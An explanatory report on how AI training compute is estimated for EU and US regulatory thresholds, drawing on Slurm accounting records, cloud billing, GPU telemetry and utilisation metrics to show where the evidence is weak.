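# Measuring training compute for regulatory reporting from operator records

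## What do training-compute thresholds count, and who must report?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have used it to identify models that fall under special safety rules. They use it because models trained with more compute are usually more capable, and because a developer can calculate compute before the model exists, while nobody can determine its capabilities that early. The European Commission acknowledges in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that compute is a rough proxy for capability. In nearly every case, only the developer can calculate a model's training compute.

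### Operations, machines and the people who run them

Training a model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers that have a fractional part, which computers store in "floating-point" form. One such operation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the abbreviation is also used for a count of them. FLOP/s means FLOP per second and measures how fast a machine works. The legal thresholds for models are set in FLOP, the total number of operations.

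Developers train large models on accelerators, chips built for this kind of arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia's A100, a GPU released in 2020, can perform at most 312 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number formats common in training. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running at peak for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Reaching the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 A100s running at peak. In practice it takes more, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another and never hold their peak for long.

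In a training run, software repeatedly passes data through a model and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numerical settings) after each pass. The large run that builds general abilities is called pre-training. Shorter runs usually follow to make the model better at particular tasks or at following instructions.

Reporting involves two parties, which are often separate organisations. The developer trains the model and must file any report the law requires. The operator runs the hardware, and may be a supercomputing centre, a cloud company or the developer's own infrastructure team. The EU's AI Act uses different terms. It calls the developer the "provider", which does not mean a cloud provider, and uses "operator" as a collective term for providers, importers, distributors and several others in the supply chain.

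### The European threshold and the duty to notify

Article 51 of the AI Act sets up a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose developers must test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A model belongs to the class if it has "high impact capabilities", which it is presumed to have when the cumulative computation used for its training is greater than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This total includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, with exceptions that the Commission lists in its guidelines.

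The European Commission also uses a lower threshold, treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test, from the Commission's guidelines, is indicative, so a model that meets it but can only transcribe speech, for example, does not count as general-purpose. Crossing 10²³ FLOP brings documentation duties, and crossing 10²⁵ adds a duty to notify the Commission.

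That second duty comes from *Article 52*. The European Commission's online text of the article requires the developer to notify "without delay", and at the latest within two weeks after the model meets the requirement or after it becomes known that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. The Commission interprets this to mean, in particular, the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer estimated it, including any approximations made where precise information was missing.

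The words "will be met" make the deadline earlier, often before training starts. Because developers reserve their machines well in advance, the Commission concludes that they should estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate reaches 10²⁵, the two weeks start then. If it does not, the developer should monitor actual and expected compute use for as long as the model is being developed or used, and notify the Commission if either total reaches the threshold. The first figure the Commission receives may well be a forecast that records of machine use cannot yet confirm.

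A developer may challenge the presumption in its notification by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it carries the burden of proof. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission may designate the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative and may fine the developer.

Under the guidelines, the developer in law, or "provider", is the company that places a model on the market under its own name, even if another company built it. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. A firm that substantially modifies another's model can also become a provider if the modification uses enough compute. It does not matter where the firm is established if the model reaches the EU market. The duties in this part of the Act fall on providers, and supplying the computers does not make a company a provider in any of these cases, so a cloud company that rents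 out 20,000 GPUs for a training run has no duties to the Commission for doing so.

### The documentation behind the number

Besides the notification, developers must keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI of the Act, it must include, among other things, the training time and the computational resources used for training, for which the Act gives the number of floating-point operations as an example. Developers of freely licensed open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless their models have systemic risk.

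The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can voluntarily sign to show compliance, turns the annex into a form. Signatories commit to having the information ready when the model goes on the market, updating it, and keeping old versions until ten years after that date. They submit it only when the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, requests it. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and ask only for the items it strictly needs.

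Three entries in the *Model Documentation Form* bear on compute, and the level of detail depends on the reader:

| Entry | For the AI Office | For national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | the period measured, in wall-clock days and in hardware days, to at least one significant figure | the period measured, in bands from "less than 1 month" to "more than 6 months" |
| Computation used for training | operations, to at least two significant figures | order of magnitude only |
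| Method of measurement | a description | the same description |

Companies that build products on the model are not among the intended readers of any of the three.

The hardware days are the most interesting item for anyone thinking about operators. A hardware day is one chip in use for one day, and the form has the developer list the chip types separately; its example is 4 × 10⁵ Nvidia A100 days and 2 × 10⁵ H100 days (the H100 is the A100's successor). That is close to what an operator's accounting system records anyway. It also gives the AI Office a way to test the total. At peak 16-bit performance, the hardware in the example could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The form's example for total computation, a few lines further down, is 2.4 × 10²⁵. Nobody meant the two illustrations to fit together, but if a developer did file them side by side, they would imply chips running at 86%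 of their peak, and an official could fairly ask how. (One possible answer is 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs it about twice as fast, and if all the H100 work had been of that kind the share would fall to a much more ordinary 53%.)

Rounding to one significant figure weakens this check a good deal, because "1 × 10⁵ hardware days" can stand for anything from 95,000 to just under 150,000.

In the form's entry on the energy used for training, a developer may write "N/A" if it lacks critical information from "a compute or hardware provider", and should then disclose what kind of information it lacks. The entry on computation has no such exception, so the developer is expected to know or estimate that number regardless of who owns the machines. This difference looks like an oversight, or perhaps an unexamined assumption, since the energy entry shows that the drafters knew developers depend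 on operators for some facts.

### What counts as a good enough estimate

The Act does not prescribe a method for working out the figure, but it allows the European Commission to set one in a delegated act (a kind of secondary legislation). The form is worded for the case where none exists. For now, the working rules are in an annex to the July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

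Developers may use any method to estimate training compute. The Commission describes two and expresses no preference between them. One starts from the hardware and how long it was used, and the other starts from the model's design and the amount of training data. The estimate must be accurate, in the developer's "best judgement", within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate. The developer should also document its assumptions, its method and their uncertainties.

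A developer that reports 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP complies with the rule if the true figure is between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10²⁵. Because the margin is a share of the reported figure rather than the true one, it allows larger overestimates than underestimates. The report can be up to 43% above the true figure but only 23% below it.

For any estimate between roughly 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the permitted error is large enough that the true value could be on the other side of the threshold. The guidelines contain no special rule for such cases. A developer must notify when "the estimated value" meets the threshold, so a developer with an honest estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ need not notify yet, although its model may in fact be over. It must continue monitoring. Because the guidelines require two significant figures, a reported "9.0" looks precise to about half a percent, but the permitted error is about 30%.

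The Commission's guidelines also count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision, which is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as much as a 16-bit one, though a developer might argue that it is half the work and should count as half. Developers have been moving from 16 bits towards 8 and below because the same chip can then perform more operations per second. Operator records of chip type and hours are therefore not enough to calculate the count. The calculation also requires the number format, which is chosen in the developer's software.

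### Where the European rules stand in late 2026

The threshold is still 10²⁵ in the European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, and the Commission can still change it by delegated act as algorithms and hardware improve. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force that same day. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) it neither suspended nor deferred the obligations for general-purpose models.

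The guidelines also appear to be unchanged. The European Commission's page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates them 18 July 2025, while a legal update, Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), gives 18 July 2026. Because the day and month match, the later year is probably a mistake, though a revision is possible.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request information, evaluate models itself, demand corrective measures up to withdrawal from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported the change on 3 August 2026 in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

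The power that matters most for compute figures is the power to request information, which Article 91 of the Act directs to the provider of the model. The Commission can ask a developer for its cloud invoices or usage records if it needs them to assess compliance, but the article does not let it request them from the cloud company.

### American thresholds

The American rules set the line ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and most of them use the number differently.

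| Rule | Training threshold | Who reports | What operators owe on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations | the developer, to the Commission | nothing |
| California, SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | the developer | nothing |
| New York, RAISE Act | more than 10²⁶ operations | the developer, if large | nothing |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | the developer, to the federal government | existence, location and capacity of large clusters |

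California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. The law covers anyone who has trained or started to train such a model, counting the computing power they intend to use as well as what they have already used. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, which include publishing a safety framework and reporting critical safety incidents to the state. Developers use the operation count to determine for themselves whether they are covered, but they do not have to file it.

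New York's RAISE Act is similar. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a training cost above $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. Illinois legislators have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

California counts "integer or floating-point" operations, while the AI Act counts only floating-point ones. This difference could matter because some chips can also do AI arithmetic on integers to save time and energy. A developer that trained partly in an integer format would have to count that work in California. In Europe, it could argue that the wording of Article 51 excludes those operations. The Commission's rule about precision would not clearly rule out that argument, because it covers floating-point precision.

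Only President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 placed a reporting duty on the people who have the machines. Section 4.2 required companies developing models above the threshold to report their training activities to the government. Separately, it required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. The threshold for clusters was a rate, a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre, which is about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster of that size running at full peak would perform 10²⁶ operations in a little under twelve days. The order also instructed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

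Even if fully implemented, the order would have given the government the locations of large clusters and some information about foreign customers. It did not require operators to report how much compute a given model had used. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to identify customers buying enough capacity to train a covered model. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, and SB 53 has no similar requirement.

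### A figure with one source

In every regime now in force, the developer calculates its own compute and decides whether it has crossed the threshold. In Europe it also chooses the method and judges the error. The Commission sees a number and a description of how the developer reached it, and can ask for more, but only from the same developer. A developer that doesn't report a model just over the threshold risks a fine only if the Commission comes to suspect it. Since 31 July 2026, the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) has let companies that build on a model report alleged infringements, which might raise suspicion, but those companies don't see the compute figures either.

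Outsiders can make a fair estimate of a model's training compute if the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of its training data, but otherwise they can do little to help. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade publication Digital Magazin, cites a figure from the Austrian regulator RTR of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's openly released Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters, well over the European threshold. The same article says that the only figures for proprietary models of the GPT-4 and Gemini class are unofficial estimates. OpenAI declined to give the training compute in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, and developers have published little about the compute of the closed models of 2026. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, but not the operation counts behind it.

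The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers how to measure and verify training compute, and treats runs that developers have declared separately from those they have not. For both kinds of run, someone other than the developer usually has relevant records. Whoever operated the machines keeps track of which customer held how many chips and for how long, in order to bill customers or allocate capacity, whether or not the developer files a notification.

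## What do operators' records contain?

A supercomputing centre's records are easier to follow than a cloud company's, because many centres use the same scheduling software and its manual is public.

### One job on a shared computer

That software is Slurm, a free program that schedules users' work and assigns it to parts of a machine. The machine consists of nodes, which are individual computers joined by a fast network. A node built for AI training usually holds four or eight GPUs.

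A user submits a job, which consists of a script and a request for a certain amount of hardware and time. Slurm doesn't give the job any GPUs unless the user requests them at submission, according to *Generic Resource (GRES) Scheduling* by SchedMD, which develops the software. Slurm gives the job a number and puts it in a queue.

A job waits until all the resources it needs are free at the same time, which can take days if it requests several hundred GPUs. Slurm then allocates the hardware to the job and starts counting its run time. Within the allocation, the user's script launches one or more programs, which Slurm treats as "job steps". SchedMD's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a job as "just a resource allocation", and some jobs launch thousands of steps.

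A job can end because its script finishes, a program crashes, a node breaks, somebody cancels it or its time runs out. SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide* describes the fixed sequence Slurm follows when it has to stop the programs itself. Slurm signals them to stop, waits a set number of seconds, kills whatever is still running, runs the centre's clean-up script and notifies the central controller. The hardware goes back to the pool, and the job's entries stay in the accounting database.

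The hours in those entries count the time a job holds its GPUs, whether or not it uses them. Virginia Tech ARC's user guide, *Slurm Overview and Quick Reference*, warns interactive users that GPUs stay assigned to a job even when nobody is using them. A training program that is loading data, or has hung because a chip failed, accumulates GPU-hours at the same rate as one running at full speed.

### Reading an accounting record

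The sacct command prints accounting records, and its manual, SchedMD's *sacct*, lists more than 120 fields. The invented record below shows the fields that matter most for training compute.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | 730214 | the number Slurm gave the job |
| User | mkeller | the person who ran it |
| Account | lang-models | the project it ran under |
| AllocTRES | billing=23552, cpu=6144, gres/gpu=512, gres/gpu:h100=512, mem=64T, node=64 | the hardware the job held, plus a charging figure |
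| Submit | 2026-03-04T01:10:00 | when the job entered the queue |
| Start | 2026-03-04T02:15:00 | when it received its hardware |
| End | 2026-03-07T02:15:00 | when it stopped |
| Elapsed | 3-00:00:00 | three days |
| CPUTime | 442368:00:00 | elapsed time multiplied by the number of CPUs |
| State | TIMEOUT | how it ended |
| Restarts | 1 | how often Slurm has requeued or restarted it |

Multiplying 512 GPUs by 72 hours gives 36,864 GPU-hours. That equals 1,536 H100 days, which is the unit the EU's documentation form uses.

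The final state, TIMEOUT, means that the job reached its time limit, and often doesn't indicate a failure. Many centres cap the length of a job, so a developer with a long run saves the partly trained model at intervals (each saved copy is a checkpoint), lets the job reach the limit and submits another that continues from the last checkpoint. A two-month run split into three-day jobs would leave about twenty records like this one. COMPLETED means only that every process ended and returned the code for success. Other states record a failed node, a lack of memory, a cancellation, or a job that Slurm interrupted to make room for a more urgent one. A job that ended in any of these ways may have used many GPU-hours first, and whether those hours count towards a model is a legal question that can't be answered from the state code.

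The "1" under Restarts is the table's only sign of an earlier run, and it is easy to overlook. Suppose a node failed 19 hours into this job's first run, and Slurm put the job back in the queue under the same number. The sacct command prints only the most recent record for a job number unless the user asks for duplicates, and requeueing resets the submission time. The table would therefore omit the first run's 9,728 GPU-hours, or 21% of the job's real total of 46,592. Slurm gives every run its own identifier, the SLUID, so an auditor who asks for duplicates can separate the two.

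It is just as easy to overcount, because one job leaves several rows. A guide from NVIDIA lists them: a plain number for the whole allocation, the same number with ".extern" for Slurm's own bookkeeping, ".batch" for the script, and ".0", ".1" and so on for the programs it launched. These rows overlap, so adding up their GPU-hours counts the same chips two or three times. *SLURM ACCOUNTING (sacct)* (2019), a set of working notes from Old Dominion University, suggests including only records whose raw job number is a whole number. Jobs that run across the end of a month can also be counted twice. A three-day job of this kind appears in the query for each month, with its full length both times, unless the user tells Slurm to cut it off at the month boundary.

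CPUTime is a job's elapsed time multiplied by the number of CPUs allocated to it. It is the field most likely to mislead newcomers, who may read a figure of 442,368 hours as a measure of work done. The figure would be the same if every CPU had sat idle, and it excludes GPU time. None of the roughly 120 fields records the number of arithmetic operations.

### What a centre chooses to record

The invented record is a good one. In a default installation the GPUs wouldn't be there at all.

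Slurm tracks processors, memory, nodes and energy automatically, but an administrator has to add GPUs to the list, according to SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)*. To record the chip model as well, the administrator must name each GPU type separately. Otherwise, "gres/gpu=512" could mean 512 H100s or 512 chips several generations older, and an auditor would have to work out which from the node names.

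Records can also overstate GPU use when several users share a chip. In *GPU Accounting*, a post to a Slurm mailing list, James (2024) reported that his site had split the eight H100s in one node into slices. A request for one small slice produced the record "gres/gpu=1", the same entry that a whole H100 would produce. The smallest slice has about a seventh of the chip's computing units, so counting it as a whole chip could overstate those hours sevenfold. Large training runs use whole chips, so the error would matter mainly for small experiments and fine-tuning.

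An administrator can also decide to store no job records. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* offers this setting for sites that want to limit what users consume but don't care about utilisation. (Records can go missing by accident as well, if the database is down for too long.)

Each site also decides how long to keep its records. By default, according to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, the manual for the database's settings, Slurm never deletes a job record. But databases grow, and a site can set Slurm to purge records after, say, twelve months. The individual entries are then permanently lost unless the site has also turned on archiving, which is off by default. Summary totals remain until the site purges those too. The ten-year retention period in the European Code of Practice covers developers' documentation but not a computing centre's database, so the records needed to confirm a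 documented figure could easily be deleted before the documentation is.

### Node-hours, service units and other charges

Centres with several machines need a common unit for charging projects, and the simplest is the node-hour, which is one node used for one hour. The invented job used 4,608 node-hours. With eight GPUs per node, that is the same 36,864 GPU-hours as before, but with two GPUs per node it would be 9,216. A node-hour total is therefore of little use for measuring compute without the number and type of chips in each node.

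Many centres charge in service units, with an hour on a powerful machine charged at more units than an hour on a weak one. Each centre sets its own rates. Slurm calculates the "billing" number in the record in a similar way, using a weight for each kind of resource. In an example from SchedMD's documentation, each processor counts 1, each gigabyte of memory 0.25 and each GPU 2. With those weights, a node in the invented job, which has 96 processors, 1,024 gigabytes of memory and eight GPUs, comes to 96 + 256 + 16 = 368, and 64 such nodes come to the 23,552 in the table.

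GPUs account for about 4% of that billing number. A centre with an expensive GPU machine would surely choose different weights, which would change the number. Slurm can also count only the resource with the largest weighted value on each node, which would give 16,384 for the same job. With no weights at all, Slurm uses the number of processors, 6,144. The hardware and the hours are identical in all three cases. The billing number isn't necessarily a price, since Slurm uses it to work out whether each group is getting its fair share of the machine.

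For estimating compute, it is better to ask a centre for the number of GPUs allocated, by type, and the elapsed time than for the charge. Both come from the same database as the charge and can be interpreted without the centre's price list.

### Rentals in the commercial cloud

Cloud companies' records of hardware use are organised by rental. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what these companies already know about their customers' use of AI hardware, based on published privacy policies and conversations with large and small companies. For billing, they record the hardware configuration the customer requested and the number of hours it was in use. To keep their data centres working properly, they also collect data on power consumption and the volume of traffic between nodes, and some record how busy each chip is. They meter the data entering and leaving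 a cluster, and sometimes charge for it.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives much the same list: chip-hours, type of accelerator, network layout, power draw and bandwidth. He rates this data as usable for oversight today, without new technology. The network layout gives some indication of what the chips are used for. Ten thousand chips joined by very fast links are suited to a single large training run, whereas the same number spread across separate machines are better suited to many small tasks.

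Outsiders can't check providers' definitions as they can Slurm's. Heim and colleagues found that no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing use. If a node breaks on the second day of a month-long rental, outsiders have no general way to tell whether the provider's records show the remaining days as used, credited or moved to a replacement.

The bigger difference is in how much time one entry covers. Customers who rent on demand are billed in units of a second to an hour, so the bill shows fairly closely when they started and stopped. Those who want thousands of chips together tend to reserve them, for days to months according to Heim and colleagues. A developer that reserves 4,096 H100s for 90 days has bought about 8.8 million GPU-hours, and the rental may appear in the company's books as a single item. During those 90 days, the developer could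 have trained one large model or thirty small ones, served a finished model to the public, or left half the chips idle for the first two weeks while its engineers fixed their software.

Heim and colleagues describe such a rental as a "compute budget" that the customer divides among its own tasks. The budget is an upper bound on the compute any one model could have used in that cluster. A tighter estimate requires knowing what ran there.

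The developer often has that information, because developers commonly run their own scheduler on a rented cluster. The scheduler may well be Slurm, in which case the developer has a database with every field described above. The operator of a supercomputing centre has the job records, including the names of the person and project behind each job. A cloud operator has a contract with a paying company and may have no job records, so a regulator who sent the same request to both operators would receive quite different kinds of evidence.

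A developer that owns its data centres may have no invoices either. Its infrastructure team will still track how much compute each internal team uses, because chips are scarce and teams compete for them, but it will keep those records in whatever form suits the company. CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed that large companies build their own tracking tools and cloud companies give customers tools to track their spending, but that there was no generally accepted standard for compute accounting. It also noted that records can be inconsistent even between divisions of the same company. Ansari likewise points out that each cloud provider's data covers only that provider's services and leaves out hardware a developer owns.

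### Telemetry and training logs

There are three layers of evidence about a training run: accounting and billing records, telemetry, and the training log. Telemetry records measurements from the hardware while it runs, such as each chip's activity, temperature and power draw. The training log is the developer's own account of the steps completed, the data processed and the checkpoints saved.

| | Accounting and billing records | Telemetry | Training log |
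|---|---|---|---|
| Produced by | the operator | usually the operator | the developer |
| Purpose | sharing the machine, charging for it | finding faults, improving performance | checking that the model is learning, recovering from crashes |
| Frequency | one entry per job or rental | from many readings a second to one every few minutes | commonly every training step or every few steps |
| Kept for | indefinitely by default in Slurm; otherwise as the operator decides | as long as the operator decides | as long as the developer decides |
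| Leaves out | whether the chips were busy, and with what | which model the work was for | hardware that was held but not training |

Slurm can sample a job's resource use as it runs and store a summary in the accounting record. One site's settings, shown in the SchedMD support ticket *not enough job data stored in slurm database*, make Slurm sample every 30 seconds. If a site tracks GPUs, the record also has fields for their utilisation and memory use. Another field holds the energy a job consumed, but SchedMD warns that this figure reflects the job's real consumption only if no other job shared its nodes.

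Telemetry proper can be far denser. On one research cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the system read each GPU's power draw every tenth of a second. That is 864,000 power readings per GPU per day, so the invented job's 512 GPUs would produce more than 1.3 billion in three days. Operators have good reason to average or delete such data once their engineers have finished with it, so the detailed readings may be gone long before a regulator asks for them. Telemetry can show that a chip was busy during a given minute, but that alone doesn't give the number of operations it performed.

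Cloud companies usually can't see the third layer. According to Heim and colleagues, they generally don't keep or inspect customers' code, data or training settings, and they design their services so that they can't. A supercomputing centre may see slightly more, because Slurm can store the scripts users submit if the administrator turns that on. A script might name the model's configuration file or give the number of training steps, but it might just as well contain only a line that starts another program.

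Only the training log links machine time to a particular model and to the amount of data that model processed. However, it omits time when the program wasn't training. If a run crashes two hours after its last checkpoint, the developer restarts from the checkpoint and repeats those two hours, but a cleaned-up log may show the repeated steps only once. The accounting records include both attempts, and the wait between them if the job kept its chips.

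### Checking two layers against each other

If the layers describe the same events, they should agree, and anyone can test this for one machine, TX-Gaia, using its public dataset. TX-Gaia is part of the MIT SuperCloud and has 224 nodes with two Nvidia V100 GPUs each. The dataset covers February to October 2021 and includes both the Slurm logs and the power readings for every GPU assigned to a job. Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had to reconcile the two sources before predicting the cluster's electricity demand in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*.

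The scheduler recorded times in Coordinated Universal Time, while the GPU readings used local time on the US East Coast. Yao and colleagues compared job start and end times in the two sources and found a gap of five hours before 14 March 2021 and four hours after it, because American clocks went forward that day. An offset like this doesn't affect total GPU-hours, since a job lasts equally long on either clock (except a job running on the night of the change, which local time makes an hour too long). But it prevents analysts from working out what a given job was doing, because the readings for a two-hour job, for example, would fall entirely outside the period in which the scheduler had it running.

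After correcting the clocks, Yao and colleagues divided the number of GPUs with readings by the number the scheduler had allocated, for each minute. The median ratio was 1.00, and the ratio was at least 0.86 in 90% of minutes. In the remaining minutes, more than 14% of the allocated GPUs had no readings. The paper doesn't explain these shortfalls. Someone checking a compute total would also want to know what share of all GPU-hours lacked telemetry, but can't work that out from these two figures.

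This gives limited support for relying on the accounting records. The cluster had 448 GPUs, a small fraction of what a model near the legal thresholds needs, and nobody there had a reason to hide anything. The telemetry covered only GPUs that Slurm had assigned to jobs, so the comparison couldn't have revealed work that bypassed the scheduler.

In the same data, changes in the number of allocated GPUs explained only 31% of the variance in the cluster's power draw from one five-minute interval to the next. The rest came from jobs whose chips drew more or less power while their allocation stayed the same, so the accounting database did not record the change.

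## How are accelerator-hours converted into operations?

Converting GPU-hours into operations requires multiplying the hours by the rate at which the chips performed those operations. A specification sheet gives only the peak rate, and chips often achieve less than half of that in training.

### The formula

The European Commission writes the hardware-based estimate as a product of four terms:

C = N × L × H × U

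Training compute in FLOP is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of accelerators, L is the time in seconds for which the developer used them, H is the peak performance of one accelerator in FLOP/s, and U is the average utilisation over L. If the number of accelerators changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period in which it is constant and adds up the results.

Job records suit this calculation well because a job normally holds the same hardware from start to end. The number of accelerators (N) and the duration (L) can be read directly from the record. Finding the peak performance of each accelerator (H) takes a specification sheet, a record that names the chip type, and knowledge of the number format the training program used. Job records don't include the utilisation (U) that the calculation needs. Some Slurm records have a field called GPU utilisation,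 but it usually measures a different quantity.

One of the Commission's worked examples is "Model H", an unnamed language model with a billion parameters. Its developer's published description gives 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. The Commission takes 989 trillion FLOP/s as the chip's peak and assumes a utilisation of 50%:

370,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

The Commission gives 6.5 × 10²³, apparently by rounding down. The calculation uses only the product of N and L, so 1,000 chips running for 370 hours give the same result as 370 chips running for 1,000 hours. In the invented job, 512 H100s running for 72 hours could have performed 1.3 × 10²³ operations at peak. At 50% of peak, they performed 6.6 × 10²², and the developer would need about 150 such jobs to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵.

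The Commission gives no reason for choosing 50%. Model H's total stays above 10²³ FLOP, the threshold for general-purpose models, at any utilisation above 8%. The choice matters much more for "Model B", an image generator trained for 200,000 hours on A100s. With a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, its total is 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, but this would fall to the threshold at about 46% and to 8.6 × 10²² at 40%. The Commission was using these models to decide where to set the threshold, so nobody's legal duties depended on the assumption. But a developer with Model B's records and no measurement of utilisation couldn't tell whether its model was above the threshold.

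### A threefold range

Language-model training typically achieves 20% to 60% of peak, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study in the Joint Research Centre's collection. They attribute the shortfall to the chip's limited memory speed and to calculations that have to wait for the results of others.

The table gives the GPU-hours needed for 10²⁵ FLOP across that range, using peak 16-bit rates of 989 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 and 312 trillion FLOP/s for the A100.

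| Utilisation | H100-hours | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.0 million | 44.5 million |
| 40% | 7.0 million | 22.3 million |
| 60% | 4.7 million | 14.8 million |

A report of "14 million GPU-hours" is therefore not enough to determine whether a training run reached the threshold. That many hours would just reach it on poorly utilized H100s, but would fall slightly short on A100s even at 60% utilization. Even when the chip type is known, the uncertainty is a factor of three, far more than the 30% error the Commission allows.

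The hours and the chip type set an upper limit on the number of operations, because no chip can exceed its peak speed. Fewer than 2.8 million H100-hours can't add up to 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, however efficient the software. But this limit assumes 100% utilisation, so it is far above what any real training run achieves, and it is higher still if the developer used 8-bit arithmetic.

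### What "utilisation" can mean

The Commission's guidelines don't define "GPU utilisation". C is a count of operations, so the formula is correct only if U is the number of operations performed per second divided by the peak number per second. Erben and colleagues define utilisation as a share of peak throughput, but the word has several other meanings among operators and in monitoring tools.

| Quantity | What it measures | Can it serve as U? |
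|---|---|---|
| Allocation | share of a machine's GPUs that jobs are holding | no |
| "GPU utilisation" in the usual monitoring tools | share of time in which any program is running on the chip | no |
| SM activity | share of time in which the chip's multiprocessors have work on them, averaged over all of them | no |
| Tensor activity | share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are active | only roughly |
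| Hardware FLOP utilisation | all operations the chip performs per second, divided by peak | yes, but it includes repeated work |
| Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) | operations the model's mathematics requires per second, divided by peak | yes |

A centre's managers care about allocation, so they may well report 95% utilisation when jobs hold 95% of the GPUs, even if some of those GPUs are idle.

The reading commonly called "GPU utilisation" comes from the chip. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the percentage of time in the last sample period during which one or more kernels was executing. A kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU, such as one that multiplies two matrices. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second, depending on the product.

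An A100 has 108 parallel streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each containing matrix units that NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores. The peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s is the combined peak of the matrix units in all 108 SMs. However, the utilization reading is 100% even if a kernel occupies only one SM for the whole second, or spends that second waiting for data. A training program sends the chip an almost unbroken stream of kernels, including some that only exchange results with other chips, so the reading can stay near 100% for weeks while the chip achieves 40% of its peak. Someone who used 98% in the formula instead of 40% would report about two and a half times the true compute.

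NVIDIA's data-centre monitoring software, DCGM, offers finer readings, described in NVIDIA's *Profiling*. One of these, SM activity, reflects how many of the chip's streaming multiprocessors (SMs) are in use, so a kernel that runs on a fifth of them for the whole interval gives 20%. But it counts a multiprocessor as active if it has at least one warp (a group of threads) on it, even when that warp is waiting for memory. NVIDIA advises that a value of 80% or more is necessary, but not sufficient, for effective use of the chip. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, written for users of an AI cluster at Harvard, uses "utilization" in another sense, for a "Real Utilization" score that relies mainly on SM activity.

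Tensor activity is the closest of these to the quantity used in the formula, because matrix multiplication makes up nearly all the arithmetic in training. A reading of 20% could mean that a fifth of the SMs were busy the whole time or that all of them were busy for a fifth of the time, but the number of operations is the same either way.

NVIDIA's documentation compares the readings in a test of a small program that only multiplies 16-bit matrices on one A100. The chip's engines are active about 97% of the time and its matrix units are active in about 93% of cycles, but it performs about 253 trillion FLOP/s, which is 81% of its peak. Clock speed probably explains the drop from 93% to 81%. According to NVIDIA, the peak assumes that the chip is running at its highest clock speed, whereas tensor activity is the share of cycles in which the matrix units are active. A chip that slows down under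 load therefore performs fewer operations per second, even if its matrix units stay active in 93% of cycles.

Tensor activity needs a correction for clock speed before it can be used as U. The corrected figure would approximate hardware FLOP utilisation, which counts everything the chip computes, including results that some training programs compute twice to save memory. The Commission lets developers leave out this repeated work. MFU already excludes it, so it fits the European count better. However, telemetry alone is not enough to calculate MFU, which depends on the model's design and on how fast the model processed its data.

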